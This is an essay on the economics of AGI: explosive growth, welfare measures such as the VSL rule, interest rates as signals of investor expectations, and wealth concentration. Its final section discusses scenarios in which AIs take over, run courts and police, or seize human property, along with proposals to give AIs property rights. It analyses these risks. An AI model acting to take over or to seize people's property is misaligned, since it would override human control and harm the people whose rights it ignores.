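These are one economist's rough judgments, and he warns that he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. Still, many of the items on the list of bottlenecks limit growth only because people want to buy them. If a government banned human labour and the renting of beaches and antiques, it would remove those bottlenecks and measured growth would explode, even though people would be worse off.

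### Do explosive-growth models rest on a knife edge?

Another criticism concerns production and would apply even if everyone had homothetic preferences. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. The AK model requires α to be exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth from adding machines fades. If it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call such an exact requirement a knife-edge condition. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, dismisses two well-known forecasts of explosive growth as trivial consequences of this sensitivity to α. It also doubts that AI researchers would escape diminishing returns, and cites an estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years.

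Setting α to 1 has some justification, however, because that value follows from constant returns to scale once machines do all the work. Land or another fixed input would make α slightly less than 1. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model with land, growth is still fast, but only while technology keeps improving.

Newer models also replace the exact condition with an inequality. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, and many combinations of values satisfy that. In a simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within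 six years.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use data to automate more of their work. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but accumulating both gives runaway growth if productivity rises with output raised to any positive power.

The same criticism applies to ordinary growth theory. Horii cites a proof by Growiec that no model can produce steady exponential growth without at least one knife-edge assumption. An economist who rejects explosive growth on this ground would also have to reject most models in which rich countries grow at 2% a year forever. The criticism is a good reason to distrust any exact long-run growth rate, but it is only weak evidence against explosive growth.

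FAI makes a better argument about demand. It imagines a pizzeria that becomes more productive the more it sells. Eventually people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. So increasing returns in one business need not cause explosive growth across the whole economy. This is close to Trammell's point about new goods.

### Inferring living standards from the value of a statistical life

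Since real GDP could miss a vast improvement in people's lives, Trammell and Jones propose a way to measure living standards without it. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, a newsletter essay on their work, gives the example of workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Their VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million.

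People with more to live for should pay more to stay alive. Let W be the utility that a person expects from the rest of her life, counting death as zero, and let m be the marginal utility of a dollar to her. A small extra risk of death, p, costs her pW. Giving up x dollars costs her xm. She is indifferent between the two when pW = xm, so

VSL = x/p = W/m

and therefore W = VSL × m. The VSL can rise because her life has improved or because a dollar has become less valuable to her. To separate the two, economists need to know how fast m is falling.

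They can work this out from interest rates by using the Euler equation, the condition that a good saving plan has to satisfy. Suppose she can lend at an interest rate i and discounts future utility at a rate ρ. Lending a dollar for a year costs her m now and brings back 1 + i dollars next year. If she has planned well, she can't gain by lending a dollar more or a dollar less, so

m this year = (m next year) × (1 + i)/(1 + ρ)

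For small rates, this means that m grows at the rate ρ − i. If the interest rate is 5% and the discount rate is 1%, a dollar must be losing about 4% of its marginal utility each year, since otherwise she would want to save more. She might die before the loan is repaid, but annuities solve this problem in the model by paying savers an extra return equal to their risk of death. Combining the two results gives Trammell and Jones's rule:

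growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + ρ − i

The rule doesn't require a list of goods, a price index or homothetic preferences. It doesn't require a measure of inflation either, because inflation adds the same amount to VSL growth and to the interest rate, so it cancels out.

Trammell and Jones find that in the United States between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars, while interest rates averaged 4.7%. With a discount rate of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If the VSL is instead assumed to move in proportion to income, the rise is fivefold. The usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods account for the difference by raising the ceiling on utility.

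Other research suggests that the usual figures miss a lot of improvement. In a study described in City Journal, two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues. After adjusting for quality, they found that Americans' consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about tenfold using existing price indexes.

The VSL results are much less secure than a figure like 2.3% makes them look. Estimated growth was 10.1% a year in the 1940s, 1.1% in the 1950s and 7.4% in the 1960s. From 1980 to 2024 it was 3.4 + 1 − 4.9 = −0.5% a year. Taken literally, this last figure means that American lives have been getting slightly worse for more than forty years. But the data source also changes in 1980. The earlier values come from Costa and Kahn's study of young men's wages in the census, while the 2024 value of $13.7 million is the one the Department of Transportation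 uses. Trammell worried in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that we would learn little from joining the two sources, because different methods of estimating the VSL give such different answers.

The choice of interest rate matters even more. An error of one percentage point in any of the three rates changes estimated growth by one point a year, which over 84 years more than doubles or halves the final result. The baseline uses the rate on Treasury bills (short-term government debt) plus one point. Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940 if the right rate is four points above Treasury bills, and that it has risen 13- to 17-fold if people can't buy annuities. Some ways of allowing for financial risk make estimated growth negative, a problem they were still working on in March 2026.

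The VSL could also have risen for reasons unrelated to quality of life. People may have become more afraid of death, perhaps because fewer of them believe in heaven, or they may now think dangerous jobs are riskier than they once believed. Trammell counts the results as slight evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for rapid improvement in people's lives.

### The VSL after AGI

Much of the evidence on the VSL comes from the wages of people in dangerous jobs, and that evidence would disappear if machines did those jobs. Economists could still study what people pay for safer cars or medical treatment, but switching methods would break the series, as the change of data in 1980 did.

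The formula would still hold if lives became safer, because it concerns small changes in risk, and extra years of life add to W. But if medicine removed nearly every risk that money can affect, people would no longer make the trades between money and risk that economists use to infer the VSL.

Extreme wealth would cause a deeper problem. Trammell and Jones suggest that another dollar may bring people like Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos almost no utility. Their m would then be close to zero and their VSL close to infinite, since they would give up almost any sum for a little more safety. Calculating their lifetime utility would mean multiplying a VSL too large to estimate by an m too small to estimate. If AGI made most people that rich, the method would fail for most of the population. New goods could prevent this by giving people something worth spending on. They could even raise m proportionally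 more than W, so that the VSL fell while people's lives improved.

Surprises would also distort the results. Interest rates depend on how fast savers expect the marginal utility of a dollar to fall, which may differ from how fast it actually falls. If an AI boom made people rich much faster than savers had foreseen, the rule would overstate the growth of their lifetime utility.

### Surveys, time diaries and energy

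GDP-B is a less radical alternative that adds survey estimates of the benefits of free and new goods to ordinary GDP. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) describes experiments in which some participants actually have to give up Facebook for a month in exchange for money, which gives them a reason to answer carefully. The median American user wanted about $38 to do so. Including Facebook raises estimated US growth between 2003 and 2017 by about 0.05 percentage points a year, from just over 1.8% to just under 1.9%. Preliminary results from more recent surveys put the benefit of 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month, or about 18% of average income. Access to ChatGPT had a median value of $25 a month in early 2025, about the same as eating bananas.

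These experiments don't depend on jobs or death risks, so in principle researchers could repeat them after AGI. They would work badly for anything that people could not imagine living without. People already give electricity and running water some of the highest valuations, and if AI ran most of the economy, they might refuse any sum to give it up. The answers also reflect what people want, regardless of how they came to want it. Brynjolfsson cites a finding that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use, and Ruan argues more generally that manipulated preferences are a problem for such methods too. Brynjolfsson's team has also begun testing language models as survey respondents. The models' median valuations of Facebook did not differ significantly from people's, but using AI to estimate the value of AI would be circular without regular checks against human answers.

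Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, propose "expanded GDP". They start from the idea that people turn the things they buy into what they actually want, and can become better at it. A shopper who finds the right product with a search engine, for example, gets more utility from the same spending. Hulten and Nakamura call this output-saving technical change, because people need less output to be equally well off. Expanded GDP is ordinary GDP plus what people would be willing to pay for such improvements. They supply the theory but don't settle how large the addition should be.

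Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect that AI could lower measured output in some cases while making people better off. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately or speeds up legal work, people get the same or better results with fewer paid transactions. Coyle and Poquiz doubt that any single number could capture the change. They compare it to the arrival of steam power, when tables of industrial inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory system. To see that, statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

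For AI, they recommend detailed records of how people use their time, which tasks people and machines do, and how firms organise their work. Time diaries would show whether AI frees people from paperwork and chores, and what they do instead. Statisticians often value unpaid housework at the wage of someone hired to do it, but Coyle and Poquiz warn that this may no longer be good enough once robots do much of it.

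They also suggest electricity output as a readily available indicator of AI use. In forecasts they collected in 2025, the power demand of American data centres grows by 7% to 18% a year until 2030. More efficient chips would weaken the link between electricity and useful computation. Trammell recommends energy for a different purpose, as an index of how fast civilisation is using up its available physical resources. Joules add up to the same total in any order, so total energy use has no path dependence. Measuring it requires no assumptions about what people want, so it can't show whether anyone is better off.

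| Measure | Question it answers | If death risks changed radically | If paid work disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL rule | How much better is it to be alive than it used to be? | Works while money can still buy a little more safety | Needs evidence from purchases instead of wages |
| GDP-B | How much do people gain from new and free goods? | Still works, but needs extra questions to cover better health | Still works if people have money and scarce things to spend it on |
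| Expanded GDP | How much further does each dollar go? | Still works, but leaves out extra years of life | Same as GDP-B |
| Energy use | How fast is the economy using physical resources? | Still works | Still works |
| Time and task records | What do people do all day, and what do machines do for them? | Still works, but records days and not the length of life | Time diaries still work, but surveys of jobs do not |

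Real GDP might still be useful as a measure of how fast the world will feel like it is changing. Trammell tentatively accepts this use, provided that people's spending on a good is a fair guide to how much attention they pay to it. Path dependence is not a defect in such a measure, because the order of events can affect how dramatic a change feels. A forecast of 30% growth would then predict a bewildering decade, but not how much better off people would be at the end of it.

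## Do prices and interest rates still say what is scarce?

Real GDP and most of the alternatives to it use prices as evidence of what people value. But a price shows only how much of something else buyers will give up for one more unit of a good, given how much they already have. It doesn't show what the earlier units are worth to them, or what the good is worth to people who can't afford it.

Suppose a household would pay $100 a day for its first ten litres of water, because it can't live without them, another $1 for the next hundred litres, and nothing for any more. If a spring supplies more than everyone wants, the price of water is zero because nobody needs another litre. But the household would still pay up to $101 a day to avoid losing all its water.

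Something similar has happened to computing. In a 2026 discussion with Imas, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell pessimistically described Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation. He said the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it that fast. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But new uses can make an abundant good scarce again. Renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared, because smarter models had made an hour of computing more useful.

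Prices also depend on who has the money. If a billionaire will pay $10,000 a month for a cottage by the sea and a homeless family can pay only $500, the billionaire gets the cottage, however badly the family needs it. If nearly all income after AGI went to the owners of machines, prices would mostly reflect what those owners wanted. That would make prices a poor guide to what people lack, though they would still be a good guide to what sells.

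### A wage in software and a wage in land

To see how much a wage of $4,000 a month can buy, we divide it by the price of some good, called the numeraire. When economists use a basket of goods to adjust for inflation, they call the basket's price a deflator. Suppose that after AGI a month's wage buys a thousand times as much software as before, but half as much land. Whether the wage has risen or fallen then depends on which good is the numeraire, and both answers are correct.

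Measured against a basket containing both goods, the change in real wages falls somewhere in between, depending on the weights and on how willingly people swap one good for the other. Suppose a worker used to spend half her wage on each. If she insists on her old basket, the software now costs her almost nothing and the land costs her entire wage, so her real wage is roughly unchanged. If she is willing to keep spending half her wage on each, buying far more software and less land, her real wage is multiplied by the square root of 1,000 × ½, or about 22.

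| Share of the old budget spent on software | Real wage if she needs the old basket | Real wage if she keeps the same budget shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Falls by 44% | Rises by 7% |
| 50% | Unchanged | 22 times as high |
| 90% | 5 times as high | 470 times as high |

Published chained indexes would give the figures in the last column if people kept their budget shares constant. The middle column is more accurate for anyone who needs housing and can't substitute better software for it.

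Claims that wages will collapse or soar are therefore incomplete unless they specify what wages are measured against. In Restrepo's model, an engineer's wage is constant in units of compute. It rises in units of goods whenever compute becomes more productive, but falls towards zero as a share of national income.

Even the prediction that wages will buy less land is uncertain. Patel points out that much of an ordinary house's value comes from being near other people, which may matter less once people are no longer the main factor of production. Suburban land could get cheaper while farmland and beaches get more expensive.

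### Byrnes's trilemma

The wage of anyone who competes with AGI depends on what AGI labour costs, which is the price of the chips, electricity and robots that do the work. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, describes two textbook principles that lead to opposite predictions about this price. The first is that there is no fixed "lump of labour". When the population grows, people find new and productive things to do, so labour keeps its value. AGI workers should likewise keep finding profitable work, which would keep the price of running them high. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, firms build more factories and get better at making it, so the price ends up lower than before. Chips and robots are manufactured, so AGI labour should become cheap.

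Together, the two principles imply explosive growth, because more AGI finds more work, which pays for more AGI. Byrnes expects growth far above 100% a year on these premises. That conflicts with a third principle, also based on a long historical record, that economies grow far more slowly. He concludes that at least one of the three must be rejected.

Byrnes explains the race between demand and supply with socks and hammers. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until manufacturers caught up, and then the price would return to about where it was. If a trillion hammers appeared in a town, they would be worthless, because nobody has a use for that many. AGI would be as easy to manufacture as socks, but unlike with hammers, the world would keep finding uses for more of it. Supply and demand would both keep growing, and the price at any moment would depend on which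 was growing faster. He concludes that there is no equilibrium in which price, cost and value settle together.

One commenter asked in reply what units the price was in. The lump-of-labour principle is about a chip's price relative to the value of the work it can do, while the mass-production principle is about its price relative to the whole economy. No general principle determines its price in tonnes of rice or houses in Berkeley. The two principles conflict only if the value that one ambitious adult can create stays a roughly constant fraction of the economy, which it would not in a fast-growing economy.

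Other commenters doubted that AGI labour would have a single price. Two-year-old AI could be cheap while the newest is expensive, as already happens. Demand might also exceed supply in one line of work and fall short of it in another. One commenter objected that a worker who brings in $500,000 for a salary of $50,000 is still a bad hire if spending the same $50,000 on AI would bring in $5 million. Byrnes answered that this assumes AI is cheap. In his example, if nearly all the world's chips were destroyed and people could make only one a day, companies would bid up the price of compute until it matched the value of the best work it could do. The commenter mostly withdrew the objection.

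An equilibrium price is still a useful idea here, as the AK model shows. If a machine costs 100 units of output to build, produces 50 units a year and loses 5 to wear, then borrowing to build one at an interest rate of 5% would be very profitable. Everyone would try to borrow, which would push the interest rate up to 45%, where the machine's net output just covers the interest on the loan. The supply of machines and the demand for them then grow without limit, while the price of each stays at 100 units of output. In this model, the gap that Byrnes sees between what AGI costs and what it is worth appears as a high interest rate.

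This works smoothly only if firms can build machines fast enough to meet demand. When a new chip factory takes years to build, existing chips can earn far more than they cost, and their price depends on the race that Byrnes describes.

Byrnes guesses that AGI will cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices, so a person competing with it directly would earn less than $1 for a ten-hour day. If a day's food costs $5 now, its price would have to fall by more than 80% before she could live on her wage. AGI might make farming that cheap, but food also needs land, which might be used for solar panels instead. Her survival depends on the price of a few necessities, so it would help her little if her wage could buy far more software than it does now.

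### What machines can't make more of

Some things would stay scarce however many machines there were. Trammell's list, discussed earlier as a possible brake on growth, includes natural resources, beaches and historical artefacts. Status goods may also stay scarce. People want them partly because others have less of them, and no number of robots can give everyone the best house in town. If ten collectors competing for a painting all become a hundred times richer, it will sell for about a hundred times as much, the same collector may well buy it, and only the seller will gain.

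Imas is more interested in what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value more because a human is involved. He thinks most of this work would be part of ordinary jobs, which makes ballerinas the wrong example. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, calls pharmacies and tells patients what is wrong with them. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis, and patients would pay extra to hear it from a person, her job would belong to the relational sector.

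Imas and his colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if they believed a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, but the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Rarity alone can't explain this, since it didn't raise the price of the AI print. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist, which mass production destroyed. If he is right, some of the demand for human work will be hard to scale up. He says economists have almost no data on how much people would pay for a human presence in most other jobs.

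Patel doubts that such work could remain a large part of the economy. He imagines a machine economy that builds its own factories and does its own research. People pay one another for coffee and ballet, but they also buy goods from the machines, which buy nothing from people. Money flows out of the human economy and none comes back, so the human share of the total economy should keep shrinking.

If people own the machines, some of the leaked spending can return. What a customer pays for a robot-made car goes to the robots' owners, who can spend it on ballet tickets or on more robots. The human share therefore depends on what the owners want, not on whether the machines themselves buy things like coffee. Lost wages alone would not make total spending collapse either. Imas finds that for spending to collapse, owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to consume and also decline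 to invest the rest.

Trammell says the share of spending that goes to human services could rise or fall. Suppose machines produce ten times as many goods, but people already have so much that the price of these goods, measured in ballet tickets, falls a hundredfold. People then spend a tenth as much on machine goods, measured the same way, and the share that goes to human services rises. In computing, the price has so far fallen by a larger factor than the quantity has grown.

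New goods could reverse this. Long ago, a Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell's main prediction is that the same will happen again. Imas agrees that if automation produces new varieties fast enough and the relational sector doesn't, labour's share will go to zero.

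The past is an imperfect guide because every good so far has needed human work at some stage of its supply chain. According to Trammell, about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting the work that went into the machines and materials.

The share of the economy that goes to services people provide to one another also depends on how much people save. If people consume half of the economy's output and spend 40% of their consumption on these services, the services make up 20% of the economy. If they consume only a tenth and invest the rest in machines, the share falls to 4%, even though they still spend 40% of their consumption on the services. Patel notes that even if Mark Zuckerberg hires many martial-arts instructors, most of his wealth is still in Meta shares. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save more than everyone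 else and could end up owning most of the economy.

Imas replies that rich industrialists have tended to want admiration, and ended up buying things and building libraries. They would also have less reason to keep investing if returns on capital fell. But Trammell argues that some rich people have always kept investing instead of spending, and that they failed to come to own most wealth only because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. If people lived longer, that spending could stop limiting how much they accumulate.

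### Interest rates as a test of what markets expect

Interest rates depend on the choice of numeraire, just as wages do. In Trammell's example, one robot can turn into a hundred robots by next year, so the interest rate in units of robots is about 10,000%. If a robot's price in ballet tickets falls to a hundredth over that year, someone who invests the price of one ticket gets back the price of one ticket, so the interest rate in units of ballet tickets is zero. Inflation-linked government bonds pay interest in units of the consumer price basket, and that rate is closer to an average of the two.

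Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use those bonds to examine whether investors expect AGI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they argue that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

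The size of the effect comes from the Euler equation, the same condition for sensible saving that the VSL rule uses. If g is the growth of consumption and, as before, ρ is the discount rate and η the speed at which marginal utility falls, it gives a real interest rate of roughly

r = ρ + ηg

Chow and colleagues set the discount rate ρ at 1% and η at 1. Before discounting, someone who will consume 30% more next year values a dollar received then at 1/1.3 of a dollar now, or about 77 cents. With discounting, she will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least 1.3 × 1.01 = 1.31 dollars, an interest rate of 31%. If her consumption grows by 2% instead, the rate is 3%.

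The American 30-year real interest rate was about 1.6%, far below 31%, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in a January 2023 blog post. No real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either such a transformation was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were making an enormous mistake. Their later paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from several countries and professional forecasts covering 89 countries.

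Low rates rule out less than the 31% figure suggests, because investors weigh rapid growth by how likely they think it is. Suppose that growth will be 2% for the next 20 years and might then jump to 30% for ten years. The formula would put today's 30-year rate at about 12% if investors were certain of the jump, about 5% if they gave it a 50% chance, and 3.3% if they gave it a 10% chance. If they expected no jump at all, the rate would be 3%. A small chance of the jump has little effect because a bond's value depends mostly on the futures in which its owner will still need the money.

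### Will a dollar be worth less to richer people?

The most important objection is that growth may not make money less useful. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), gives the example of television, which has become better as well as cheaper. If a dollar will buy much better things in future, people may want to save more, and interest rates could fall as AGI arrives. Longer lives could have the same effect, since someone who expects money to buy extra decades of healthy life in 2050 has a strong reason to save now.

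Trammell's model of new products suggests how strong the effect would have to be. Marginal utility in the model depends on consumption per product, so the formula becomes r = ρ + η(g − n), where n is the growth rate of the range of products. The range would have to expand by 28% a year for 30% consumption growth to produce the same 3% interest rate as 2% growth with no new products.

Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept marginal utility high, or if people cared only about having more than others, interest rates would still respond to the risk of extinction but not to the prospect of beneficial AI.

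In the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin calls this objection one of the two or three best arguments against the thesis, but gives two reasons why it doesn't convince him. Growth and interest rates have risen and fallen together in the past, even though people were also inventing new goods. And in an economy growing at 30% a year, people would be rich enough to afford life extension without having saved for it. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because AI might change how much growth comes from new goods and how much from more of the old ones, and Halperin says nobody has properly measured that mix even for the past. The second fails for anyone who would die before the treatment became affordable.

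A stronger reply is that Decker considers only what savers want. If machines return 45% a year, nobody will lend at 3%, however much they look forward to future goods. In the AK model, new goods make people save more and the economy grow faster, but the interest rate stays at 45%. New goods can hold interest rates down only if the extra saving lowers the return on investment, or if machines lose value relative to the things people consume, as the robots did relative to ballet. Halperin also stresses demand for capital. He told Beckworth (2026), in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, that borrowing to build data centres was probably already raising interest rates.

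### Who owns the gains, and who buys the bonds

The formula also treats everyone as one average saver. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The economist Scott Sumner finds the assumptions about income distribution in such models implausible. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that interest rates rise, because it assumes that wealth determines how much AI labour each household will control. Households then want to hold capital when AGI arrives and will lend it only at a higher rate.

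Evidence from the release of new AI models is inconclusive. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. On the simplest reading, each release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or made them think extinction or a world of unlimited plenty slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi can't rule out other explanations, such as Maresca's, or the possibility that good news about AI makes American government debt safer. But investors seem to take transformative AI seriously enough to change what they pay for bonds with no direct connection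 to it.

Real rates have since climbed. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% when Halperin spoke to Beckworth in March 2026, the highest in at least 20 years. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that by August, market measures of real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments both sold more bonds. The ten-year real rate was 2.95% in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026).

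It is hard to tell how much of the rise in interest rates is due to AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, notes that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in November, and blames the rise on government deficits. Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably has more to do with central banks fighting inflation. He admits that expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, and uses rates only to rule out confident expectations of something like 30% growth soon.

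That conclusion still holds for growth that would make an extra dollar much less useful to the people who buy bonds. Rates of about 3% are hard to explain if investors are confident of such growth within the next decade or two. The same rates would make sense if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of it, or if they expected AGI to bring many new things worth saving for without raising the return on investment.

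## What would it mean to be wealthy after AGI?

Wealth works as a claim on future goods only if three conditions hold. A railway shareholder, for example, can live off her shares if the law treats her as their owner, the railway still makes a profit, and her dividends buy things she wants. AGI could separately make each of these conditions more secure or cause it to fail.

### How owners could end up with everything

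*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) begins with an argument from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book, *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. If owners accumulated more machines than workers could use well, the return on each machine fell and wages rose.

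Suppose 100 machines earn their owners $10 each. If doubling the number of machines cuts earnings to $4 each, the owners' total income falls from $1,000 to $800, and workers gain. If machines don't need workers, 200 of them might still earn $10 each, which doubles the owners' income to $2,000. When the rich save and buy more machines, this limits inequality in the first economy but widens it in the second.

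Trammell and Patel expect AI to bring about the second kind of economy through what they call full automation. Machines can then make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People may still work, perhaps for high wages, but nearly all income comes from owning things. Incomes therefore become about as unequal as wealth, which has been more unequal than income in every country and period on record. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

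Even a Gini coefficient of 0.75 is probably too low for an automated economy, because richer and poorer people own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and an ordinary house near Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. That puts the Gini coefficient for shares at about 0.9 or higher. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

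If everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return after AGI, inequality would settle at some high level. But suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year, and one reinvests all of the returns while the other spends half of them. The saver is 77 times as rich as the other after 50 years and about 6,000 times as rich after a century. In the past, accumulation on that scale would have lowered the saver's returns and raised other people's wages.

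The rich may also earn higher returns, because some of the fastest-growing firms sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Company founders still make new fortunes, but if AIs founded the companies, those fortunes would go to the AIs' owners. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for workers who had too few. Over time, almost everything would belong to the heirs of people who started rich, saved most of their income, and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt.

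To prevent this, Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital, especially large inheritances, at steeply progressive rates. Governments would have to act together, since an owner can escape one country's tax by building her next machines in another. If she starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all her returns in the one with the lower tax, she will have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade at a 5% annual return, or after a year at 100%.

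The tax would also slow growth, and by more than it would today. In the earlier AK example, a tax that lowered the saving rate from 20% to 15% would cut growth from 5% a year to 2.5%. In notes added after publication, Trammell and Patel accept that governments could equalise living standards without discouraging saving, by taxing consumption at a flat rate and paying the revenue out equally to everyone. But a few people would still own the machines, and Trammell and Patel worry about the power this would give them.

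### Who enforces the title?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* that the conclusion follows from the premises, but objects that Trammell and Patel leave some of those premises unstated. For the conclusion to hold, people have to survive alongside machines that can outthink them, remain the main owners of capital, and stay in control of their own decisions. The law also has to protect property on any scale, up to the galaxies that Patel imagines today's investors leaving to their descendants. Mowshowitz finds that last premise especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth, since a government strong enough to take a large part of every fortune could also take the rest.

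*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) explains that a property right is, in practice, usually a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row means something because a state can detect violations and is able and willing to overpower whoever commits them. Anyone who assumes that property is secure is therefore assuming something about who holds power. If AIs kept the share registers, decided the court cases and staffed the police, a shareholder's claim would hold only as far as those AIs obeyed the law.

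Trammell and Patel consider whether ordinary people would keep any power. On one account, democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise, so democracy might fade when nobody needs their work. They answer that people can also get power from being able to destroy things, and that AI may spread this ability widely. They hope societies could find a safe way to turn that ability into a say in lawmaking. Mowshowitz sides with Kulveit, who expects people's share of useful military force to vanish along with their share of capital. A government that feared such threats would also have good reason to disarm the people making them.

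Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that AI will change society so completely that ownership no longer matters. Benevolent superintelligent AIs might even out differences in wealth, either at once or over a generation or two. He isn't optimistic about this, because companies and governments will each want AIs that obey them. He thinks it more likely that democratic governments will use taxes to shrink great fortunes once capitalism is no longer needed for growth.

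*On Owning Galaxies* goes further and argues that human property is very unlikely to survive. It argues that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over, and an AI that didn't care would have no reason to honour human property rights at all. Many AIs might respect one another's property without respecting people's. Alexander replied in the comments that AIs might instead do what companies now try to train them to do, which is to serve users, obey the law and defer to some kind of board. Money and shares could then survive because the people in charge benefit from them and nobody has time to organise a revolution. He defends this only as one possibility among many, but Trammell and Patel's argument depends on a future roughly like it.

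In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, which would give them a reason to respect human property even if they don't care about people. His main analogy is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, win the ensuing war and divide the proceeds. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and crops. AIs with their own savings would have the same reason to leave human savings alone.

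Suppose AIs own 99% of everything and people own 1%. Seizing the human share would make the AIs about 1% richer. It wouldn't be worth it if it raised their chance of later losing everything by even a little over one percentage point. On this reasoning, people become safer as their share of wealth shrinks, provided the AIs see the seizure as a threat to themselves.

Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on that condition in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. Filan argued that AIs could distinguish owners who produce something from those who produce nothing, so productive AIs would have little to fear from a seizure. Assadi replied that most AIs can expect newer models to make them obsolete, and will then live off their savings too. Filan suggested that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people and so never become obsolete. Assadi also argued that even the most advanced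 AIs could suffer if the seizure alarmed weaker ones and they refused to work for the same pay.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everyone else, if AIs can cooperate so well that they don't need property to keep the peace, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs may own things. He discusses nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed a much less technologically advanced society that had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The danger is greatest if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly and separately from human society. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance that AI will improve its own software explosively fast, so he expects AIs to join the human economy gradually.

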